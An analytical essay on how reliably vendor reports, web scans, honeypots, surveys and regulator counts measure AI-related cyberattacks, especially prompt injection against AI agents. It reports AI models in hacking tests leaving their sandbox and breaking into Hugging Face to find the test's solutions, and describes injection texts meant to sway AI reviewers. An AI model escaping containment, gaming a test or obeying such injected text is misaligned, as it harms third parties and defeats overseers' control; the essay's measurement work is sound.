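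Their data end in 2018 and don't cover AI agents, but the same preferences would affect what vendors publish about agents. Suppose a customer gets an undeserved payment from the refund company's agent by emailing it a sentence copied from an online forum. The technique is simple, the victim is obscure and nobody has heard of the attacker. This kind of fraud could be the company's most frequent problem and still hardly appear in its folder of threat reports.

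### Cases that victims and lawyers keep quiet

Many cases are never available for vendors to publish. Investigators usually promise their clients confidentiality. They can often publish a case without naming the client, but if only a few companies run a particular kind of AI agent, the technical details may identify the victim. Victims also have reasons to stay silent. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of malware research, mentions embarrassment before customers and regulators and the risk of revealing new products to competitors.

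Lawyers add another filter. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examined their role through 69 interviews, mainly with investigators, insurers and lawyers. When a company with cyber insurance discovers an attack, it calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. The lawyer then often hires the investigators on the victim's behalf, because people who sue a company in the United States can demand its documents, including a forensic report that lists its mistakes, but courts may protect material that investigators prepare to help a lawyer give legal advice. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) attributes lawyers' dominant role in these investigations partly to this promise of confidentiality.

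Because the protection is uncertain, many lawyers prefer that no report exists. One lawyer told Woods and colleagues that investigators wrote a report in about 75% of cases before a ruling on a data breach at the bank Capital One, and in at most 25% since. An investigator estimated that fewer than 5% of cases involve a request for a formal report. When investigators write one, some lawyers edit it line by line, and one investigator recalled a long argument over whether a report could state that "the server was vulnerable". One of the largest US cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

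Some of the investigators also publish threat reports. In 2022, CrowdStrike was on 13 insurers' lists of approved investigators, Mandiant on 10 and Verizon on 6. These companies may still count a case in their statistics when no investigation report was written, since their staff know what they found, but Woods and colleagues didn't trace whether they do. Without a written record, however, outsiders have nothing to check, and interviewees said that attacks become hard to reconstruct after months or years.

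The loss may also skew the record towards certain causes. A missed software update makes a victim look negligent, while a flaw that nobody knew about doesn't. Suppose that missed updates cause 80 breaches and unknown flaws cause 20, and that lawyers keep the cause out of writing in 75% of the breaches from missed updates and 25% of those from unknown flaws. The written record will contain 20 missed updates and 15 unknown flaws. Unknown flaws will make up 43% of the record but only 20% of the breaches, so a reader might buy defences against them when faster patching would prevent more harm.

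Woods and colleagues didn't measure how these habits affect security, and their interviewees had reason to avoid blaming their own professions. The interviews also mostly concern the United States. Still, many participants from all three professions agreed that the habits could make it harder to learn from attacks.

Most insurers accepted oral briefings, even though they pay when controls fail. According to Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on the attorney-client privilege tactic shaping every IR investigation*, some reportedly paid out over 130% of their premium income in the worst years of ransomware. But insurers may also have to cover the damages if a report helps someone sue the victim. A minority of underwriters complained that they couldn't learn which controls worked.

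Police work can delay publication too. If officers are watching a criminal's server or preparing arrests, they may ask victims and vendors to say nothing that would alert the suspects. Most such cases can be published later, so the delay mainly makes the latest year in a series appear to have fewer incidents than it did. Mandatory reporting to authorities can recover some hidden cases, but only if the authorities publish usable totals.

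### The case for taking the reports seriously

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* defends AI companies' misuse reports, including Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign, against readers who dismissed them as marketing. Forrester's analysts agree that the reports are marketing, since businesses hesitate to buy AI they don't trust. But they argue that only the companies that run the models can see this activity, and that security teams who ignore the evidence will be unprepared when such attacks reach them. They also expect each company that publishes to pressure the others to do the same. If the reports drew only scorn, AI companies could easily stop publishing them, and everyone would know less about how AI is misused.

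Others besides AI companies can sometimes see how attackers use AI models. Sophos discovered an intruder who was using a dozen AI agents when it investigated a rogue device on a customer's network. It could see which tools the attacker used and that one agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Sophos calls the case unusual, so AI companies probably hold most of the evidence. That makes their reports valuable but doesn't make them reliable, because nobody can contradict a company when only it has the evidence.

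Forrester is right that cynicism has drawbacks, but readers can believe a case without treating it as typical. One credible account of an attacker automating an intrusion is reason enough for a company to test whether its monitoring would detect one. Forrester also advises security leaders to use the disclosures as "ammo" for larger budgets. The right increase depends on how often the attacks happen, which the disclosures don't show. Forrester sells advice to these leaders and ends the article by inviting clients to book a session. It also argues that readers shouldn't hold Anthropic and OpenAI to the standards of security vendors. That position became harder to defend once Anthropic had a security product.

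Another defence is that reputation keeps publishers honest, because a rival with the right expertise can expose a false claim. Outside researchers exposed false claims in the MIT paper on AI and ransomware, and according to Techzine the accompanying blog post was then given a more neutral title. But the outcry took more than six months, even though the paper's title page named Safe Security as the employer of two authors.

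The critics could check that paper because it made claims about well-known criminal groups and cited public documents. Rivals seldom have the evidence to check a vendor's private cases. The two vendors that Bouwman and colleagues compared had almost no indicators in common, even for the same attackers. Customers seldom have that evidence either. In Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds*, Bouwman says of this market that "the buyers don't know what they are buying". A vendor also gains little by exposing an omission that its whole industry shares, such as the neglect of victims who can't pay.

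Vendors' reports are still useful. In a study of 54 attacks on infrastructure, Emeksiz and colleagues found that vendors' public research covered 16 attacks (29.6%) that seven other kinds of source missed. They take the low overlap that Bouwman and colleagues found as a sign that paid feeds would add little more. It could equally mean that paid feeds would add a lot, since two feeds with little in common each contain much that the other lacks.

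Vendors' defenders can also point to findings that seem to hurt sales. A reader can weigh such a finding with Bayes' rule:

odds that it is true after publication = odds before × P(published if true) / P(published if false).

Suppose a reader thinks a vendor's finding is equally likely to be true or false. If the finding helps sales, the vendor might publish it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Publication then raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 60%. If the finding hurts sales, the vendor might publish it 30% of the time when it is true and 3% of the time when it is false, and publication raises the probability to 91%. These publication rates are invented, but they show why it matters whether a finding really goes against the publisher's interest.

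Sophos' conclusion that evidence of entirely new attack types "remains limited" deserves little extra credit for candour. Alarm about new attacks sells security products, but Sophos mostly sells detection of familiar attacker behaviour. It also concludes that AI has produced no new kind of intrusion that "existing detection architecture cannot address", which would reassure anyone thinking of buying or keeping its products. Its conclusion about new attack types is still probably correct, because Verizon found much the same in Anthropic's data on banned accounts. Sophos' admission that its telemetry often can't reveal an attacker's use of AI is more damaging to a company that sells telemetry, although it also supports the suggestion that the problem is bigger than anyone can prove.

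### What a useful report would disclose

Publishers will still have commercial incentives, but they could give outsiders enough information to correct for the resulting bias. The table lists six pieces of such information and what Sophos' *AI Security 2026* provides on each.

| Item | What readers need | What Sophos provides |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | What counts as an AI attack and how strong the evidence must be | Clear categories, but no standard of evidence |
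| Inclusion rule | How the publisher chose its cases and how many it left out | No rule |
| Denominator | The number of cases investigated and the number that involved AI | "Thousands of incidents a year" and over 625,000 customers, but no number of cases with AI |
| Changes in detection | New products, customers or search methods since the last count | A warning that AI use is often invisible, but no history of how analysts looked for it |
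| Funding | Who paid for the work and what they sell | Sophos' name throughout and sales contacts on the last page |
| Checkable evidence | Technical traces, test results or data that others can examine | Many links to sources, but no test results for its main case |

The best part of the Sophos report is its three categories of attack: those in which AI only produces material, such as code or a phishing email; those in which malware queries a model while it runs; and those in which AI pursues a goal a person has set. But Sophos doesn't say how certain its analysts must be before they assign a case to a category. In one ransomware negotiation, the criminals sent the victim an analysis of the stolen data, and Sophos "strongly" suspects that AI wrote it. Analysts would disagree about whether to count that as an AI-assisted attack, so two honest counts could differ widely.

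The missing denominator matters more here than the lack of information about changes in detection, because Sophos doesn't claim a growth rate for AI attacks among its customers. If Sophos investigated 4,000 incidents in a year, it could have found AI in 20 of them (0.5%) or in 400 (10%), and the case studies could be identical either way. Sophos could publish both totals without identifying a client or raising legal objections.

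Test results would be most useful in the case of the intruder who used AI agents to get malware past security products. In their notes, the agents claimed near-universal success against those products, including Sophos'. Sophos says the evidence didn't fully support this, but a vendor has a stake in whether its own product failed. Readers could judge for themselves if they knew how many malicious files the agents tested and how many each product caught. Sophos also says the agents did weeks of work in days, but it gives no timed comparison with a skilled person.

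The refund company would have the same problem with the Untrusted Data Scanner, a Sophos filter that checks outside content for prompt injection before an AI agent reads it. Sophos reports a low false-positive rate in early results but gives no figure. If the company receives 10,000 honest customer emails a day, the filter would wrongly flag 10 of them at a rate of 0.1% and 200 at a rate of 2%.

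## Counting attacks on AI systems themselves

A low false-positive rate would make Sophos' filter cheaper to run, but the filter prevents losses only if hostile emails arrive, the agent would obey them, and obeying them would cost the refund company money. Studies of attacks on AI systems usually measure one of these conditions, and readers often mistake the result for a measure of another.

### Attempts, successes and harm

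For any one kind of attack,

harmful incidents per company per year = attempts per company per year × share of attempts that succeed × share of successes that cause harm.

A red team, a group of specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, measures only the share of its attempts that succeed. Because it makes all the attempts itself, its results don't show how often real attackers try.

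Suppose a red team gets an agent to obey hidden instructions in 50% of its tests. If real attackers make 0.01 attempts per company per year with the same success rate, and one success in five causes a loss, the expected rate of harmful incidents is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001 per company per year, or one a year among 1,000 companies. An insurer with 1,000 such clients might conclude from an accurate count of losses that the agents are safe, while the red team would conclude from equally accurate test results that they are highly vulnerable.

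The incident rate could rise quickly. If attempts doubled every month, they would be 1,024 times as common after ten months, and the same agents would have about one harmful incident per company per year, though the red team would still measure 50%. Such growth is possible because an email costs almost nothing to send and attackers can copy a text that works.

A success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each hostile email independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

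### Hidden instructions on the public web

Outside the laboratory, most published counts of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input) cover web pages, because anyone can search them. Planted text becomes an attempt against a particular agent only when that agent reads it.

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most complete count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They found 27,860 matches for 3,963 typical phrases. Many matches were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, and reviewers confirmed 12,075 (43%) as prompt injections. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 per million pages and 11 per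 million hosts.

The team added 3,312 cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 cases on 2,042 hosts. The added cases came from searches for the phrases themselves, so they have no denominator. Dividing 2,042 by 24.8 million would therefore overstate the rate per host sevenfold.

At least 58% of the 15,387 cases were harmful if disrupting the AI counts as harm, but about 1% were if the definition covers just attempted theft and destructive commands. The largest group, 8,894 cases, tried to disrupt the AI, mostly by telling it to produce nonsense. Khodayari and colleagues call this group offensive, but most of the Common Crawl cases (81%) came from the sites' own operators, and the usual target was software that copies websites' content. Other texts asserted copyright or protected personal data (4,093), tried to expose bots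 (3,096), or promoted a product, source or job candidate (1,521). Only 13 tried to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions, and 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database.

Google published a similar scan in April 2026. It searched for typical phrases in several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Google's Gemini model classified the matches, and people then checked the results. In March, Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, had described what it found in the company's telemetry.

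| Study | What it searched | Cases found | Harmful aims | Tests, pranks and nuisances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two search engines for machines | 15,387 | 13 data theft, 157 destructive commands | 8,469 demands for nonsense; no separate count of tests or pranks |
| Google | Several Common Crawl editions | No total | A "small number" aimed at data theft, and some destructive commands | Many pranks; most malicious cases looked like experiments or pranks too |
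| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' telemetry | No total; 12 cases described | 14.2% data destruction, among other aims | 28.6% demands for irrelevant output |

Google and Unit 42 judged similar prompt injections very differently. Unit 42 rates a hidden instruction to delete a database as critical because it grades severity by what the author apparently wanted. It explains that defenders can seldom tell which injections succeed. Google found comparable instructions, thought them unlikely to work, and attributed most of them to individual site owners playing around. Unit 42's rating describes the harm an attack would do if it succeeded, so adding up its "critical" cases would not give a count of serious incidents.

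Some of the texts clearly came from criminals. Unit 42 found a scam ad for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve the ad, but it knows of no confirmed case in which this method worked against a deployed ad checker.

Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Like CrowdStrike's 89%, this figure is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. If they were as small as 25 and 33 pages, chance alone could explain the rise. The archive's editions also differ in size, and Google doesn't state whether it adjusted for the difference.

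Some later reports described attempted attacks as successful. TechForge (2026), a trade publisher, covered Google's scan with the claim that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". AgentGuard's *Web-based indirect prompt injection in agent browsing* (2026), a security advisory, lists agents sending out users' data among the "observed outcomes" of the Unit 42 cases, but Unit 42 had reported no such outcomes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* is more careful. It covers Google's scan alongside one by the vendor Forcepoint and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across sites as a sign of organised tooling.

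Khodayari and colleagues measured how often injections succeeded in a limited setting. They took 100 distinct injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial models such as GPT. It was highest, at 8%, when small models received plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden. Some of the low rates make the models look more resistant than they are, because about a quarter of the runs with raw web data ended in an error, often because the page was too long. Following the instructions was also often harmless, as when a model switched to German.

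If 8 pages per million contain injections, an agent that reads 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter about three injections a year. If it obeyed 1.6% of them, it would obey one roughly every 22 years. Applying a red team's 50% success rate to the same three encounters would give one or two successful injections a year, but that would combine the frequency of amateurs' attempts with the success rate of experts.

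The estimate is still a poor guide for the refund company. Its agent reads emails that strangers send it, and Common Crawl contains no private email and little from social media. The phrase search also misses disguised wording and most other languages, and it can miss hostile text that a site shows only to AI visitors. A scan also doesn't give a yearly rate. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, so the count mostly reflects text that had been online for a long time.

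### Decoys and exposed servers

Decoy systems record attempted attacks as they arrive. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) used four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine that requires no password by default. Two decoys were in a commercial cloud and two were on a university network. Over 84 days from late June to September 2026, they received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

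In 79% of these requests, the visitor asked only for the software's version or a list of models. Another 19% were sent to the functions that run a model, and the most common prompts were simple sums, probably to check whether a working model would answer. Just over 1% (3,983) were attempts to download, create, copy out or delete models. A few visitors tried to read stored passwords and keys or to install cryptocurrency-mining software.

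The attack rate therefore depends on the definition. Each decoy received about 866 requests a day, but only 12 a day tried to manage models, and one every six days pointed to a sensitive file. A single address sent one decoy 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the study's total, so even a large rise in the total could come from one machine. Elzer and colleagues also warn that research scanners and web indexers visit every public server. Yet they describe the 16,682 requests that an earlier decoy, HIVE-AI, received in 20 days as "attack requests", although that works out to 834 a day, close to the rate for their own decoys.

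These decoys had no model behind them and no data to steal, so no request to them could have become a breach. Whether the same request would have worked on a real server depends on that server's software version, settings and contents. Decoys can measure the attempt rate for servers that anyone on the internet can reach, but a company that keeps its server behind a login should expect far fewer attempts to reach its model.

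Scans count the servers exposed in this way, not the attacks on them. Elzer and colleagues cite nearly 20,000 Ollama servers visible on Shodan at one time, and a study by Xu and colleagues that found 152,137 in total over 362 days. If both counts covered the same kind of server and the number online stayed steady, the average server was visible for about 48 days (20,000 × 362 / 152,137). The total may count some servers twice because they changed address.

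### IBM's 97%

For its annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, IBM has the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, study organisations that have suffered a breach. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of 600 such organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97%, or about 76 out of 78, lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who and what can use a model and its data.

The corresponding figure for 2026 is 92%. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations, about 120 of which (roughly one in five) reported an AI-related breach. With so few cases, the margin of error for the difference between the two years is about 6 points, so the fall from 97% to 92% may be due to chance.

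The rise from 13% in 2025 to about 20% may not be real. In 2025, another 8% of organisations didn't know whether anyone had compromised their AI. If all of them had been victims, the 2025 share would have been 21%. Neither figure is a base rate for companies in general, because all the organisations had been breached in some way.

IBM's data also give some indication of how often successful attacks cause harm. In the 2025 edition, 60% of AI-related incidents led to compromised data and 31% to disrupted operations. The incidents without compromised data wouldn't count as breaches under the DBIR's definition.

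The 97% sounds like proof that missing controls cause breaches, and IBM concluded in 2025 that ungoverned systems are "more likely to be breached". But like Sophos' figure on multi-factor authentication, the 97% needs a comparison group. The usual measure of a risk factor is the odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of lacking the controls among victims / odds of lacking them among comparable firms without a breach.

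Among the victims, the odds are 97/3 = 32.3. The odds ratio then depends entirely on the other firms:

| Unbreached firms without the controls | Their odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 97% | 32.3 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3 |

If 90% of all firms lack the controls, those firms have 3.6 times the odds of a breach compared with firms that have them. At 97%, the odds are the same for both groups, and at 99% the controls would appear harmful. Few companies had any AI access controls in early 2025, so the higher percentages can't be ruled out.

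The 2026 edition comes closer to having a comparison group, because it gives a figure for all the organisations studied: only 40% used access controls on AI models and data. If 20% had an AI-related breach and 8% of those had the controls, then 48% of the rest must have had them, since 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.40. The odds ratio for lacking the controls, comparing organisations that had an AI-related breach with the rest, would be (92/8) / (52/48), or about 10.6.

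That is much better evidence than the 97%, but still shaky. IBM describes the victims as lacking "proper" controls, and an organisation that has just been breached may well decide that the controls it had weren't proper. If 30% of the victims had some controls, the odds ratio would fall to 1.7. The comparison firms had all suffered some other breach too, so they may be unusually careless. Access controls are probably worth having anyway, for the same reason that applied to the refund agent's permissions, but IBM's surveys don't show how many breaches they would prevent.

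IBM's other widely quoted figure for 2026, a 56% rise in AI-driven attacks, concerns attackers who use AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that such attackers were behind one in four of the breaches studied, up from 16% in 2025. The same article gives the average cost of a breach as $6 million, although IBM's figure is $4.99 million.

### Incident databases

Several public collections gather cases from many sources, but they contain only published cases and so are not a census. Whatever keeps an attack from being published also excludes it from these collections.

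MITRE ATLAS, which applies the approach of ATT&CK to AI systems, catalogues attackers' methods and illustrates them with case studies, some of which are exercises by researchers. It was not designed to measure frequency. Elzer and colleagues used it to code what visitors did to their decoys, and found examples of 14 of its 16 tactics. Under "Initial Access", they recorded visitors using a server that they had built without a password. Nobody had broken into anything, but a chart of these codes would resemble a complete intrusion.

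The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from the public, mostly news articles, which its editors group by event so that ten articles about one event count as one incident. It covers all kinds of harm from AI, so attacks on AI systems make up only part of it. Events that no journalist heard about are usually missing.

The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects news coverage and uses AI to summarise and label it. One entry, *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026*, concerns a forecast by the credit-reporting company Experian, which four news sites ran under the same headline on 2 December 2025. The monitor filed it as an "AI hazard", meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm. The label fits that definition, and the entry states that no specific incident had occurred, but it also lists affected groups, including the general public, and types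 of harm, including economic loss. Anyone who counts incidents and hazards together would therefore count a company's press release about future attacks as a sign that attacks are increasing.

Even when every entry describes a real event, totals based on press reports depend on what interests editors, so they can rise while attacks stay level. The way events are dated and grouped can also distort the counts. The monitor's entry for Anthropic's test incidents, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, although the events took place between April and July and included intrusions at three organisations. A monthly chart would therefore show them as one event in September.

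### What AI companies found in their own logs

Those incidents involved no outside attacker. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. During a test of their hacking ability, the models had left a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the test's solutions.

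Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), gives an unusually clear denominator. Of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, six led to unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations. In each case, Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

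Anthropic's count went from zero to three within two days, for reasons unrelated to the models' behaviour. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. Hugging Face did detect its intruder, but that intruder had compromised its platform. If victims mainly notice the largest intrusions, cases that become public without a search of the AI company's logs will be few and unusually severe.

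OpenAI's count also grew as it searched. In an update on 28 July, it mentioned a few accounts that its models had accessed during other tests. In September, the company disclosed six more cases and introduced a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the same Axios story as calling the problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known".

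An episode under investigation may turn out to be harmless, so tens of thousands of investigations don't mean tens of thousands of break-ins. But undisclosed cases very probably exist, since both companies found more when they looked. If another AI company has disclosed nothing, it may have had no incidents, or it may not have searched. We can't estimate other companies' incidents from Anthropic's rate of one run in 23,500, because four of the six runs came from a single test and all six took place in one partner's test environments. Another company could have had none if its tests were better isolated, or hundreds if it made the same mistake in a more popular test.

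Legislation may not make these disclosures compulsory. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July and that cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The bill would require companies to report certain serious events, but only those outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in happened during a test.

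## Estimating how often attacks happen

Several governments collect data on cyberattacks, through surveys or by making companies report them. Most of these data cover attacks of every kind and don't record whether the attacker used AI. But they come closer to a base rate than a vendor's case count does, because they describe a known population, such as all UK businesses or every company in Japan that handles personal data.

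### Sources with a denominator

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same share as a year earlier. The research company Ipsos questioned a sample chosen to represent UK businesses, so DSIT can estimate that about 612,000 of the country's roughly 1.4 million businesses identified one.

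Most of these attacks did little damage. About half of the affected businesses (51%) experienced only phishing, and the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was zero. Only 1% of businesses reported ransomware, down from 3% in each of the two previous years. In Sophos' survey, about 43% of organisations had been hit by ransomware. Company size probably explains part of that gap, since 81% of UK businesses have fewer than ten employees. Because the 1% is rounded, it could stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, or about 7,000 to 21,000 businesses.

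DSIT's data also give a base rate. The department estimates that UK businesses experienced 5.19 million cyber crimes in a year, of which about 70,000 were not phishing. That is between three and four crimes per business per year, or about 0.05 (one every 20 years) excluding phishing. Victims experienced a mean of 19 crimes and a median of three, so a few businesses with very many incidents account for much of the 5.19 million.

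DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* warns that organisations can describe only the attacks they detected, so the survey tends to underestimate how often attacks happen. If the refund company's agent obeyed a hidden instruction and nobody noticed, the company would honestly answer that it had not been attacked. The interviews took place between August and December 2025, so the results do not cover 2026.

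Mandatory breach notices are more current. Japanese companies must tell a regulator when personal data leak or may have leaked, and the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts 2,094 reports of unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October 2026. The count excludes banks, telecoms companies and government bodies, which report through other channels, and attacks that don't expose personal data, such as a fraudulent refund. It can also include the same event twice, because a company and its contractor may both report it. The commission's table doesn't give the number of companies, so it can't be used to calculate a rate, but the count is useful for measuring a trend because the set of companies that must report hardly changes from month to month.

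Insurers have a good denominator because they know how many policies they sold, so they can divide claims by policy-years. But only 47% of UK businesses have cyber insurance, and insurers hear of few of their breaches. According to DSIT, the most disruptive breach cost 95% of affected businesses less than £4,000. If a hypothetical policy made the customer pay the first £5,000 of any loss, fewer than one in 20 of these breaches would be large enough for a claim. Claims data are therefore a better guide to how often expensive attacks happen than to how often attacks happen overall.

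Police data miss most cases too. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. If police received 1,500 reports of some attack, a reporting rate of 15% would imply 10,000 attacks. But 15% is an average over very different crimes. If the rate for this attack were between 5% and 30%, the total would be between 5,000 and 30,000. A change in the reporting rate could also be mistaken for a change in the number of attacks. If the rate rose from 15% to 20%, police would receive a third more reports even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

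In DSIT's survey, 40% of the businesses that had identified a breach reported their most disruptive one to someone outside the organisation. This is consistent with the American figure, because the British figure leaves out breaches that businesses didn't notice or considered less disruptive, and it includes reports to outsiders other than the police.

### Estimating what the sources miss

Sometimes nobody has found a single case of an attack. Suppose the refund company has experts read 1,000 randomly chosen customer emails and they find no hidden instructions. If a share b of all emails were hostile, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − b)ⁿ. The largest b that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none is the 95% upper bound:

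(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives b ≈ 3 / n.

For 1,000 emails, the bound is 0.3%, so an agent that handles 10,000 emails a day could still be receiving 30 hostile ones. If the experts checked 10,000 emails and found no hidden instructions, the bound would drop to 0.03%, or three a day. If they recognised only half of all hidden instructions, the bounds would double, because the formula becomes 3 / (n × chance of detection).

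The same formula shows that the absence of known EchoLeak victims proves little. More than 10,000 businesses used Copilot, so if someone would have noticed every attack, the formula suggests that at most 0.03% of businesses were attacked. If each attack had only a 10% chance of being noticed, the bound would be 0.3%. The formula also treats each business as an independent trial, but an attacker who knew of the flaw could have used it against hundreds of businesses in a day.

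When two organisations have each collected cases, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the police know of 120 attacks on AI agents, insurers know of 80, and 12 attacks are on both lists. The police then know of 12 of the insurers' 80 cases, or 15%. If they are equally likely to hear of any attack, they know of 15% of all attacks, and the total is 120 / 0.15 = 800. In general,

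estimated total = cases on list 1 × cases on list 2 / cases on both lists.

The two lists contain 188 different attacks, so about 612 of the estimated 800 attacks would be on neither. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations from animals they catch twice. When the overlap is small, a difference of a few attacks changes the estimate a lot. If chance had put 8 attacks on both lists, the estimated total would be 1,200, and with 18 it would be 533.

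The lists are seldom independent, which is a bigger problem. A large, conspicuous attack is likely to reach both the police and an insurer, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose there were 50 conspicuous attacks, of which the police heard of 25, insurers heard of 20, and both heard of 10. Suppose there were also 2,850 quiet attacks, of which the police heard of 95, insurers heard of 60, and both heard of 2. The lists would again contain 120 and 80 cases with an overlap of 12, and the formula would again give 800, although the true total was 2,900.

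Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If victims who call their insurer tend not to call the police, fewer cases appear on both lists, which raises the estimate. Failing to recognise the same case on both lists has the same effect. If 24 attacks were on both lists but analysts matched only 12, the estimate would be twice what it should be. This is a serious risk in threat intelligence because vendors use different names for the same attackers.

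Bayes' rule, used earlier to weigh findings that hurt a vendor's sales, also shows how much to discount a report that the vendor would probably have published whether or not attacks had increased. Suppose a security team thinks there is a 30% chance that attacks on AI agents have at least doubled this year, and then a vendor's annual report announces a surge in its headline. If the vendor would write such a headline 95% of the time when attacks had doubled and 80% of the time when they hadn't, the odds rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19, and the team should raise its estimate from 30% to 34%.

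A sudden jump in a regulator's count deserves more weight than a vendor report. If such a jump had a 50% chance of appearing when attacks had doubled and a 2% chance otherwise, it would multiply the odds of a doubling by 25 and raise the probability from 30% to 91%. Ten vendor reports like the one above would raise the probability from 30% to 70% if each rested on separate evidence. If all ten repeated the same data, they would count as one report and raise it only to 34%.

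### Did attacks rise in the autumn of 2026?

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs that let AI agents run hacking tools, and security testers originally built them for legitimate work. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and named a framework called ARTEX as the predominant one, but the agency gave no counts. It also said that the attackers used known weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

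A count of AI-assisted attacks can rise for four reasons:

reported AI attacks = attacks × share that use AI × chance of a report × chance that someone recognises the AI.

If attacks rose by 50%, the share using AI by 50%, the chance of a report by 30% and the chance of recognising AI by 40%, the count of reported AI attacks would roughly quadruple (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.4 = 4.1). Recognition may well have improved in the autumn, because investigators who have seen ARTEX once know what traces to look for. A count of all reported attacks, with or without AI, is better evidence that attacks in general increased, because it doesn't depend on the share using AI or the chance of recognising it.

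The Japanese regulator's table is such a count, and it shows a large rise. The daily rates below are its monthly figures divided by the number of days in each month.

| Period in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day | Over 100,000 people affected | Number of people unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to July | 726 | 6.0 | 26 | 41 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 | 57 |
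| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 45 | 197 |

Reports arrived almost nine times as often in early October as between April and July. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month, so the rate was already well above that in the spring.

Better reporting alone can hardly explain the jump in October. If the number of attacks had stayed the same, the chance that an attack led to a report would have had to rise almost ninefold. Since that chance can't exceed 100%, it would have had to start at about 11% or less. Extra caution among companies would also mostly add reports of small incidents they previously ignored, but known breaches affecting more than 100,000 people rose about thirteenfold per day, more than the total did.

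Duplicate reports are a more serious alternative explanation. One break-in at a contractor with hundreds of clients could produce hundreds of reports, and the table doesn't show how many reports concern the same event. Reports are also dated by when the regulator received them, so some of October's may describe older intrusions that companies found when they checked their systems after seeing the news. But even if duplicates had doubled the October count and more diligent reporting had added another 50%, attacks would still have almost tripled. A large real increase in Japan is by far the most likely explanation, though its exact size is uncertain.

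The table can't show how much of the increase came from AI, because the regulator doesn't record whether attackers used it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, which goes beyond the regulator's data. The NCSC's account makes AI a plausible cause, but a flaw in one widely used product could also have caused a sudden jump.

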